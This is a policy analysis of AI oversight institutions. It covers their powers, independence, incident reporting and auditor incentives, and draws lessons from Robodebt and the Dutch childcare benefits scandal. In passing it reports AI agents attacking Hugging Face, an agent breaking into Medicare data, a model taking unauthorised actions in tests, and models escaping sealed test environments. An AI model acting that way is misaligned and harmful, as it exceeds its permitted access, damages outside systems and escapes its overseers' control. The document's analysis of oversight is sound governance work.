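| Body | Legal basis | Access to information | Power to act | Independence | Staff and budget | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Can demand documents and access to models | Commission can order changes, recalls and fines | Part of the Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Requests for information since August 2026 |
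| EU national authorities | AI Act and national laws | Can demand documents | Can order corrections, withdrawals and fines | AI Act requires it | Each country decides | Little yet, because the main high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| UK AI Security Institute | No statute of its own | Companies' consent | None | Part of the government | About $80 million a year | Research on more than 30 advanced systems |
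| UK sector regulators | A separate law for each sector | Legal powers within the sector | Orders and fines within the sector | Mostly separate from ministers | Varies | Some incident reports, but no central picture |
| CAISSI (US) | Division of the Commerce Department | Companies' consent | None | Informal reporting to the White House | $10 million a year | Stopped publishing its test reports |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | President's decision | Requests, plus the powers of its members' agencies | Only through those agencies | Reports to the president | Four leaders from existing agencies | Pressed Anthropic over the visa applications |
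| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | Compulsory incident reports | None over models, but the attorney general can sue | Part of the governor's administration | Part of a general emergency agency | Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold |
| New York's new office | RAISE Act | Compulsory reports from January 2027 | Attorney general can sue | Part of the state's financial regulator | Part of a larger department | Reporting has not started |
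| Cyberspace Administration of China | Cybersecurity law and AI rules | Can inspect services and question providers | Can order corrections and suspensions | Part of the ruling party's structure | National body with provincial offices | Separate rules for several kinds of AI service |
| Australia's planned regulator | Bill planned for 2027 | Compulsory notices planned | "Significant penalties" planned | Undecided | Undecided | None |

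### The EU's AI Office and national authorities

The AI Office's powers come from a statute, so a developer that refuses to cooperate risks a fine. The Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but some of them promote European AI or write guidance rather than investigate companies.

The office is weakest on independence. The Commission wants Europe to build more AI and has proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. It also negotiates with the United States over trade, so a decision to recall an American model would not be purely technical. There is no public sign that such concerns have affected a case, but the office has had enforcement powers only since August. The AI Act requires national authorities to work independently, but they depend on their governments for staff, and many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them.

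The Hugging Face attack was an early test of EU oversight. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The EU's rules don't require an independent outside investigation after such a report, though the AI Office could have investigated the attack. The most detailed public account by outsiders came from three researchers OpenAI invited.

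### Testers in Britain and America

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal right to access AI models and relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this as one of ten gaps in British oversight. Others are the lack of mandatory incident reporting, of independent checks on companies' safety claims and of a power to stop a dangerous system.

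The institute has still achieved more in public than most of the bodies in the table. It was the first to report the unauthorised actions of Claude Mythos 5 in its tests. Its first report on trends in frontier AI, published in December 2025, drew on research into more than 30 systems. So far, goodwill has been enough to get the institute useful access, but it might not be if the institute wanted to examine a model that the developer preferred to keep private.

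British regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, have legal powers only within their own fields. Well before the incidents of 2026, Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in *AI incident reporting* that sector regulators would collect some reports but would probably miss new kinds of harm from the most capable models. He also said that the responsible department had no up-to-date overview. He suggested that the government start by reporting failures of the AI it uses in public services, which it could do without new powers over companies.

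If an agent repeated the Medicare break-in on a British statistics portal and read no personal data, the data protection regulator might have no case, and the medicines and financial regulators would have no reason to get involved.

The American counterpart of the UK institute is a small centre at NIST, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). METR used about $400,000 worth of free model access in its six-day inquiry at OpenAI. If CAISSI had to pay for similar access, 25 such inquiries would use up its entire annual budget.

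CAISI also has unstable leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now runs the centre as well. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but extra money would do little for public oversight if the results stayed secret. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government engineers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards.

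### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House's Super Intelligence Force, by contrast, has political weight but no testers of its own. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to President Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

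Clayton said in an interview that he wants Americans to see the government as "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). He also rejected the idea that an AI system's autonomy excuses its developer: "If your product does that, you are responsible." But Congress has given the Force no powers of its own, so it has to rely on the powers of its members' agencies. Ferguson's FTC, for example, can demand documents from companies.

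The FTC is already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and its chairman, Ferguson, now helps lead the Force, which is also responsible for keeping America ahead in AI. A company might hope that good relations with the Force would help it in the investigation, and a rival might suspect that they had. Keeping Ferguson off the Force, or having him step aside from those cases, would have avoided that suspicion.

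The Force has so far asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. According to Stan, the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The advisers' findings could improve the Force's recommendations but can't replace technical staff during an incident.

### California and New York

California chose an existing agency, the Office of Emergency Services, to receive incident reports under SB 53. The office mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It is used to taking urgent calls and coordinating other agencies, which would help if an AI system disrupted a power grid. It also receives summaries of large developers' assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. From 2027 it must publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it, without identifying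 details.

The office can't fine anyone. Only the state's attorney general can seek the law's penalties in court, and in November he sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

The law's first big test went badly. Officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, as GovAI notes. The problem is the definition of a critical safety incident, so a better-staffed office would not have changed the outcome.

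Governor Gavin Newsom published proposals for changing this, drawn up by four outside experts, on 18 November. The state would set minimum safety standards itself, require independent tests throughout training and use, and collect reports of more kinds of incident, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Officials could order an emergency shutdown if a developer refused to contain a dangerous system, and could limit the use of AI to design further AI. The legislature would have to pass all of this, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January.

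New York put its new AI oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The choice makes some sense because the department already knows how to examine reluctant companies. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, her administration said the office would assess large frontier developers and report every year. Developers have had to register since November 2026, WXXI News reported, but mandatory incident reporting doesn't start until January.

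The office will hear from only a handful of companies. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this leaves out a growing part of the risk. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. By early 2026 there were also hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many of which could browse the web or control a computer. Large developers may be unable to notice when one of these goes wrong, so Matias and Zhang want a reporting system that doesn't depend on them.

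### China's Cyberspace Administration

China's Cyberspace Administration writes rules, receives incident reports and enforces the rules itself. Under the 2023 rules for generative AI, it can inspect a service, and the provider must explain its training data and algorithms. If a provider refuses to correct a serious breach, officials can suspend the service. China has since added rules on labelling AI-generated content and on services that imitate human companions, as well as guidance on agents.

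Companies take these rules seriously. In July the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would switch off customisable humanlike agents as the rules on imitating people took effect. The EU's AI rules have not produced results as quickly.

But the administration is also an office of the Communist Party's central leadership under another name, and one of its main jobs is controlling what people can say online. It has little reason to publicise a failure that would embarrass the party, so its record on AI incidents is hard to judge from outside, however strong its formal powers are.

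### Australia's plan

As late as April 2026, the Australian government planned to rely on existing laws, which its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) said would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. On 10 November, seven weeks after disclosing the Medicare break-in, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator.

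He also released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the break-in. The government's statement says that it "accepts the recommendations and has commenced work to implement them", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Accepting them commits the government to less than it seems to:

- Recommendation 3 asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines, covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents.
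- Recommendation 4 asks it to explore ways of encouraging timely reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for developers who disclose them.
- Recommendation 8 asks departments to consider changes to criminal law, including an offence of "failure to prevent" harm.

EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that none of this creates a reporting duty or sets a start date. Albanese has promised to go further by making reporting of security breaches and independent evaluation of frontier models mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and is also considering duties to keep models secure at every stage of development, manage serious risks and publish safety frameworks.

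The proposed offence deals with a weakness of ordinary computer crime laws, which usually require intent. A developer could be guilty even without intending harm, if its model did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to work. Much would depend on what a court considered reasonable. A company that had ignored its own monitors would be easier to convict than one whose agent did something that no expert had foreseen.

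The review was not independent. The prime minister's department ran it with several agencies, including Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, both of which had handled the incident. The government has not published the findings, so outsiders cannot check whether the agencies judged themselves too leniently over the inbox that staff checked once a day.

### One AI regulator or many

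Australia is moving towards a single AI regulator, while the UK leaves the work to its sector regulators, whose staff already understand hospitals or banks and have legal powers over them. If an AI system misreads scans, staff at a medicines regulator can recognise a dangerous error and know whom to contact.

A single regulator makes better use of scarce technical staff. Suppose a country can hire 30 people able to investigate a frontier model. If it divides them among ten regulators, each gets three. The Hugging Face inquiry needed three people, so one such case would occupy a regulator's whole team. A single body could put ten people on a difficult case and still have 20 for the others. It could also recognise that strange failures in a hospital, a bank and a school all come from the same model.

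If a government underfunds a single regulator, fills it with loyalists or lets the industry win it over, no other body can compensate. CAISI's troubles would matter even more if it were America's only overseer of AI. When there are many regulators, each may assume that another is responsible.

A reasonable compromise would be a central office that collects all reports and lends its testers to the sector regulators, which would keep their powers. The UK already has the testers and regulators, but it mainly lacks a duty to report and a place to send the reports.

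### Testing and enforcement together or apart

The AI Office can test a model, and the Commission, which it is part of, can then order changes. This is efficient, because nobody has to persuade a second agency that the results are serious. But a company that expects a fine will probably send lawyers along with its engineers and volunteer as little information as possible. An office that approved a model last year may also be reluctant to find that the model was dangerous all along.

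Australia plans to have a new regulator impose penalties while the existing AI Safety Institute keeps testing models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The article also reports doubts about whether the regulator could find enough skilled staff. Engineers can speak more freely to testers who cannot penalize them, which is also why pilots report their mistakes to NASA rather than to the FAA.

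A separate tester needs a reliable way to pass its findings to the enforcer. Services Australia did not involve the AI Safety Institute in the Medicare case. The institute and the enforcer would need rules on when the institute must pass on a finding, and companies would need to know those rules in advance.

The review points to Australia's Limited Use protections as a possible model. When a hacked company gives information to the Australian Signals Directorate, regulators generally can't use that information against the company, though they can still obtain the same facts in other ways. If Australia extended these protections to AI, a developer could report a near miss early, and regulators generally couldn't use the report against it.

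Testing can be kept separate from enforcement without making the tester depend on developers' goodwill. Parliament could give the UK's institute a legal right to see models and still leave fines to another body. The Commons committee's list of gaps suggests that Britain lacks roughly this arrangement. At present the institute has to weigh every harsh finding against the chance that a developer will give it less access to its next model. There is no evidence that it has softened a report for this reason, and its publication of the Mythos 5 results suggests that it hasn't.

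### Public inspectors or private auditors

Governments have trouble hiring AI experts because companies pay them far more. California is therefore building a market in private auditors. Newsom signed two laws for this in 2026:

- SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations", which assess the safety of AI systems and models.
- AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

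Neither law appears to oblige developers to have their models audited, since the experts' proposals of November would add that duty.

Private auditors can grow faster than a government agency and pay competitive salaries. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. METR, for example, made some of its editing decisions in the Hugging Face report to avoid discouraging future invitations.

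The experts propose that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. A simple calculation shows when this would work. Suppose an auditor has k clients that each pay the same fee f per year, and expects to keep them for n years. A harsh report raises the chance of losing that client by q, so it costs the auditor qnf on average. If the auditor goes easy on the client instead, the state catches it with probability c and takes its licence, which costs it all its clients. The average cost of that is cknf. A harsh but honest report is the better choice financially if

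cknf > qnf, or equivalently c > q/k.

The fee and the number of years cancel out. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, an auditor with ten clients will be honest as long as the state catches more than 3% of lenient audits. For an auditor with two clients, the state has to catch more than 15%. There are only a few frontier developers, so their auditors will tend to have few clients, and the threat of losing a licence will deter them least, even though their audits cover the greatest risks.

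The experts' other suggestion seems better for this reason. If state officials assigned the auditors, a developer couldn't drop one over a harsh report, and q would fall close to zero, though developers would still pay for the audits. Neither measure would prevent an auditor from going easy on a company that it hoped might later hire its staff.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a third arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could have asked about the agents' message board in May or June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, while an annual audit would probably have come too late.

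But embedded evaluators work on the company's premises and have only the access it allows. They may also start to see the staff as colleagues, much as auditors in other industries do. To be useful overseers, they would need the right to warn the authorities without asking the company first. California's experts propose extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, which could cover some of these evaluators. A public inspector with a legal right of entry wouldn't need that protection, but the state would have to find and pay one.

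### Statute or voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that week that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. According to Stan, Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on implementing it. In December the signatories accepted deadlines for hiring auditors and introducing minimum controls.

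The accord's great advantage is speed. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and some of its main duties will not apply until 2028. An accord is also easy to revise when the technology changes, whereas only the legislature can change the reporting rules in California's SB 53. That law took effect in January 2026, and by July a serious attack by AI agents had already fallen outside those rules.

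The same flexibility makes an accord unreliable. A signatory can leave or interpret its promises loosely, and a company that never signed has made no commitments. If each company picks its own auditor, the auditors will feel the soft pressure that Saurous described. The accord also depends on the current president's interest in it. The Force's leaders can embarrass a company that breaks its word, but this works badly when its competitors have broken theirs too.

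A public promise may have some legal consequences. If a company falsely told customers that it met the accord's standards, the FTC could argue that this was deceptive. That would help with false claims about safety, though a company could avoid the problem by saying very little.

The EU's code of practice falls between voluntary and mandatory oversight, because developers can choose whether to sign it but must meet the AI Act duties behind it. This keeps the details easy to update. Congress could do something similar by requiring developers to report incidents and undergo outside audits, while leaving the technical details to standards that NIST could revise every year.

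### How 24 countries score on incident reporting

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) compares how well 24 countries have prepared for failures of advanced AI. The countries include the United States, China, the UK, Australia, France and Germany. Zeng Yi of Renmin University in Beijing and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent also contributed, so some of the companies that would have to report failures helped with the study.

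Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and used the answers to grade it on 22 topics, from D (lowest) through A to S (highest). The grades for incident reporting depend on a few conditions.

| Grade | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | An official channel for reports, a legal duty to report, a formal way of sharing the information and a published record of handling a specific incident; also either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident in a public database |
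| A | A channel, a legal duty and a published record |
| B | A channel, a duty or a way of sharing information; or both a published record and an official response |
| C | A published record or an official response |
| D | None of these |

Incident reporting is among the weakest topics in the study, with only 6 of the 24 countries reaching A or S. Sixteen countries reached these grades for setting and updating technical standards, which governments have evidently found easier than running a system for reporting failures. Sixteen, not necessarily the same ones, reached them for monitoring risks. Seven did so for the organisation and resources of government oversight, and seven for warning other countries and practising emergencies with them.

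The study gives no overall ranking and warns against reading the results as one. The warning is wise because the criteria record whether a mechanism exists, but not much about how well it works. They don't cover how quickly a company must report, how much it is fined for not reporting, how many people read the reports or whether anyone corrected the fault. For example, a country that requires reports within a month, sets no fine and has published a single case would get an A, while one that requires them within a day, fines companies heavily and employs 200 investigators would get a B if it kept all its cases confidential.

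A country can also get the top grade without collecting reports of near misses, as long as officials have responded to an incident in a public database. The budget question has a similar weakness. It covers only whether dedicated money exists, so CAISSI's $10 million would count as much as a budget eight times as large.

Some counting rules also affect the results. Only laws that mention AI count, so China's one-hour deadline for cyber incidents at critical infrastructure is excluded. France, Germany and Italy all get credit for the same EU law, while American states' laws can count for the United States. The researchers recorded a "no" if they found no public evidence of a mechanism, which puts secretive governments at a disadvantage. That rule seems fair, since a reporting channel that people can't find is unlikely to receive many reports.

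The legal information ends on 31 August 2026, before the Force existed or Australia announced its regulator. Australia could qualify for an A by passing its law, opening a channel and publishing one case it had handled, and it would keep the grade even if the new regulator had too few staff to handle a second case.

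## Why authorities act late even when warned

A regulator with enough staff and strong powers can still fail to act on a warning. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits system, for example, both wrongly demanded money from benefit recipients for years after people inside the government had pointed out the fault.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was a simple automated rule that used no machine learning. Australia's Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, often the whole year, and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight.

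By law, benefits depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, truthfully declaring no income. Their annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the system would count A$500 as income for every fortnight on benefits. Unless they could prove otherwise, they could receive a demand for repayment.

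Officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, saw this problem before the system existed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) dates their first written warning to November 2014, and *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists many later ones.

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
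|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2014 | A policy official at Social Services writes that averaging does not accord with the law | Social Services tells Human Services nothing before Christmas |
| January 2015 | Social Services tells Human Services that it does not support the proposal | In March a cabinet committee approves a version that doesn't mention averaging and says no new law is needed |
| Early 2016 | A compliance officer objects that staff must raise debts where none exist | The full automated system starts in September |
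| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press reports many wrong debts, and welfare groups write to the minister | Human Services pauses the system, makes some improvements and resumes |
| July 2017 | The tax office demands assurances about the use of its data, and a barrister argues publicly that averaging is unlawful | The scheme continues |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advises in a draft that averaging is not permissible | Nobody finalises the draft or acts on it |
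| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advises that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The government stops the practice on 19 November |

The government did not stop until five years and 12 days after the first written warning. According to Lawyers Weekly, Human Services took six weeks to share even the Solicitor-General's advice with Social Services.

A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), says the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says there were more than 500,000 victims.

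Redress continued for years after the refunds were announced in May 2020. A court approved a A$112 million settlement in June 2021, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, and another A$475 million in June 2026. Services Australia expects the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*, more than 13 years after the first warning.

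The royal commission blamed haste, a lack of interest in whether the scheme was legal, and dishonesty among officials eager to deliver the savings ministers wanted. The commission found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have thought the legal problem had gone away.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six of those people, heard 39 witnesses in private and reached a milder verdict in March 2026. It found that one official had deliberately misled colleagues preparing the cabinet submission, and that another had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister at the time. It also accepted that some officials honestly believed averaging was legal, because the department had long used it as a last resort when a manual investigation found nothing better.

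If the milder account is right, punishing liars would have solved only part of the problem. The honest officials needed someone who would tell them clearly that they were wrong and who had the power to stop them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority made parents repay whole years of childcare allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, sometimes over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. By an early count, it wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud between 2005 and 2019. Later counts from the redress scheme are higher.

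From 2013 the authority used a model that learned from past applications and gave new ones a risk score. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications without knowing why their scores were high. For years, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

The model influenced whom officials checked, but the demand for full repayment came from a harsh reading of the law. A fairer model would have spread the harm more evenly but would not have removed it.

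In the best-known internal warning, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, wrote in a March 2017 memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. The national ombudsman recommended compensation for the same group that August.

No single decision ended the practice. In October 2019, 31 months after the memo, the highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law it had upheld for years. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry blamed all three branches of the state. It found that parliament and ministers had made a law without exceptions for hardship, that the tax authority had treated whole groups of parents as suspects, and that the courts had allowed it to do so.

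The government promised €30,000 to each wronged parent that month and resigned in January 2021. Redress was still under way in 2026, and the state secretary in charge of it was Sandra Palmen.

### Why the warnings had so little effect

#### Dependence on the department for facts

When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in early 2017, he relied on the departments to tell him what legal advice they had. Social Services first gave him a new, favourable opinion that one of its own lawyers had written after the investigation began. He had to press for the 2014 advice. When he received it, officials told him that Human Services had since changed the design to meet the legal concerns, which was untrue.

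The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the Robodebt system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then used his report against critics for more than two years, which probably made the scheme harder to stop than if he had never investigated. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a legal duty for officials to help the Ombudsman and stronger powers for him to obtain information. An AI regulator that has to ask a developer which logs exist is in much the same position as the Ombudsman was.

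#### Fear of blame

By 27 January 2017, Human Services had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people. Stopping then would have meant admitting a mistake that affected that many people. By 2020, the refunds alone involved 381,000 people. Each month of delay made the admission more embarrassing, which gave officials another reason to put it off.

The Department of Human Services could also avoid a general admission by settling individual cases. Several members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected the debts in those cases and did not appeal, but kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't easily use them. The 2018 draft opinion from the outside law firm Clayton Utz (see table) had no effect, partly because nobody was obliged to act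 on a draft.

#### Unclear responsibility

Social Services was responsible for the law, and Human Services ran the system. Two Social Services officials told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that they had found the proposal laughable, or so bad that they wanted to swear. But they did not say so when they first met their colleagues from Human Services, who seem to have taken the meeting as encouragement.

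A senior official at Social Services later accepted an assurance that the system would not use averaging, and did not check. Morrison relied on both departments. So nearly everyone could believe that someone else had dealt with the legal question.

#### A high burden of proof

Recipients had to disprove their debts with records up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Critics similarly had to prove the scheme was unlawful before the government would stop it.

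The formal legal advice of December 2014 was a single sentence, which said only that such debts "may not" be consistent with the law. That was a reasonable way for a lawyer to express doubt, but it was easy to ignore. If the government had needed a written opinion that the scheme was lawful before starting it, the same doubt would probably have stopped it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission calls such a requirement the most obvious and effective safeguard.

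#### Scarce political attention

Robodebt was one of 51 budget proposals from a single group of departments in 2015. The cabinet's budget committee considered these and those from other departments in four-to-six-hour meetings over about six weeks. Ministers mostly read summaries from the finance department, so a warning had little chance of reaching them unless it was in the summary.

Attention also faded after the scandal. The Australian Government accepted all of the royal commission's recommendations, at least in principle, and by February 2026 it had made the recommended changes to the budget process. But the commission had also asked it to consider a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Consultation on the framework ended in January 2025, and in November 2026 there was still no date for a draft, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia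 quyết định hành chính* (2026).

The same article reports a new warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group. The group says that a government tool used to decide how much home care older people receive often underestimates their needs, and that the staff who use it are not allowed to correct the result.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that even well-run departments face. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. For example, an early British royal commission on the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from unpaved roads. Once a technology's effects are clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge concluded that societies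 should worry less about prediction and choose technologies that they can correct later.

Robodebt was not a case of this dilemma, because officials knew about the fault in November 2014 and abandoning the plan would have cost only the expected savings, many of which never came. General-purpose AI fits better. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, the text had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, largely because of ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022.

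The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026, 1,929 days after the proposal. Negotiation and adoption took the first 1,198 days, ending when the Act entered into force in August 2024. Legislators made the other 731 days a transition period so that companies and authorities could prepare.

AI changed a great deal in that time. METR, in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), measured the length of task that models complete half the time, expressed in the time a skilled person would need. Over the full series since 2019, this length doubled about every 196 days. At that rate it doubled nearly ten times while the EU was legislating and preparing:

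1,929 / 196 ≈ 9.8 doublings, and 2^9.8 ≈ 900.

Models could therefore complete tasks roughly 900 times as long. A model that can do a day's work instead of a minute's isn't hundreds of times as likely to hurt someone, and better safeguards could make it safer. But a legislator who studied the models of 2021 would have learned little about the models the law now covers.

Passing the AI Act sooner would not necessarily have made it better. If the EU had adopted the original text within a year, the Act would have had no rules for the models that now worry the EU most.

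### Ways to act sooner

#### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger commits an authority to act when a measurement crosses a set threshold, so that officials don't have to reargue the case for acting while under pressure. American bank regulators have used triggers since 1991. In the 1980s regulators had let insolvent savings banks stay open, hoping they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress therefore tied regulators' actions to a bank's capital. If a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets or less, regulators generally have 90 days to close it or justify a different action.

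The results were mixed. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2011 that the rule had not prevented heavy losses in the financial crisis, because a bank's capital often falls only after its other problems are well advanced. A trigger should use a measure that changes early, preferably one that the regulated party doesn't control. In the Robodebt case, the trigger could have been three tribunal rulings against averaging, which would have paused new debts until a court settled the question. For an AI developer, a second escape from a sealed test could stop all tests of that kind until outsiders had examined both escapes.

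Triggers also cause false alarms. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The regulator suspended the rule after it closed the market on two of its first four trading days. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt.

Even a fairly reliable trigger will sometimes go off by mistake if an authority checks it often. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, the chance of at least one in a year is about 41%. Requiring alarms in two consecutive weeks would cut this to about 0.5%, if errors in different weeks are independent, but it would delay the response to every real emergency by at least a week. It makes sense to let a single alarm prompt a minor, reversible step, such as pausing a test, and to require more evidence for withdrawing a product.

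#### Delegated rule-making

Legislators can set a law's aim and let a smaller body update the details. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, does this well. Its members can agree on faster cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind all members after about six months without another round of ratification. The original treaty only required rich countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century, but by 1992 members had agreed to end most production by 1996. It helped that few companies made the chemicals and that substitutes were becoming available, which is not true of AI.

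The AI Act lets the European Commission change the amount of computing power above which it presumes that a model belongs to the most capable class. The European Parliament or the member states can object within three months.

Delegation weakens accountability because voters can't remove the officials who write the rules. Robodebt shows why this matters, since the statute correctly relied on actual income in each fortnight, but officials in practice used a different rule that was easier to automate. A delegated power therefore needs firm limits in the statute, published reasons and a quick way to challenge its use in court.

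#### Expiry dates

When a programme has an expiry date, somebody has to decide whether to continue it. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress gave the US government wider power to obtain business records but set it to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed the power several times with fairly little change. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect millions of people's phone records. Congress had to vote on the power again because it was due to expire in June 2015, and this time it ended the bulk collection.

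The deadline gave opponents a chance, but they also needed new facts. The government extended Robodebt to further tax years in two budget updates, in 2015 and 2016, but neither extension led to a proper legal review. An expiry date is more useful if renewal requires new evidence from someone outside the programme.

Expiry dates also partly address the danger of setting rules too early. A threshold based on today's training methods may be pointless in three years, and if it lapses, legislators have to look at it again. But a divided parliament could also let a useful rule lapse.

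#### Regular exercises

Boston's hospitals had practised repeatedly for disasters before the marathon bombing of April 2013. Three people died at the scene, but every injured person who reached a hospital survived. The drills probably helped, though so did the number of major trauma centres nearby and the medical staff already at the finish line.

Exercises may also rehearse the wrong emergency, and they achieve little if nobody acts on their findings. In October 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic, and concluded that the country was not sufficiently prepared. Much of the recommended work was unfinished when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. Officials can ignore an exercise's findings like any other warning unless a named person has to fix the problems by a set date.

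## Whether AI risk is mainly a governance problem

Australia could have ended Robodebt at any time without new technology, because officials knew what was wrong with the calculation and what the correct one was. Nobody had both the power and the will to insist on the correct one. If most AI risk is like this, the best investments are rules, inspectors and deadlines. Otherwise, even a well-run regulator could fail, because nobody would know what to require of developers.

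The claim that AI risk is mainly a governance problem means that most of the risk people can reduce depends on what institutions require, check and correct, rather than on unsolved engineering problems. Institutions include companies as well as governments, so a developer that skips its own safety review has a governance problem. An engineering problem is unsolved if no known method would reliably prevent the failure, however much a company spent. For example, engineers know how to cut off a test environment's internet connection, but not how to guarantee that a model with internet access won't attack anyone.

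Someone could accept that AI risk is mainly a governance problem and still expect a catastrophe, because they think institutions are bad at their job. The claim also compares two quantities that nobody has measured, so the case for it depends on arguments and examples.

### Companies leave known safeguards unused

*AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who helped to establish the field, distinguishes technical safety research, which studies how to build AI that works as intended, from governance research, which studies whether people have the incentives, time and resources to build and use it well. For example, a company that knows how to test a model thoroughly may still not do it, because it fears that a rival will release first.

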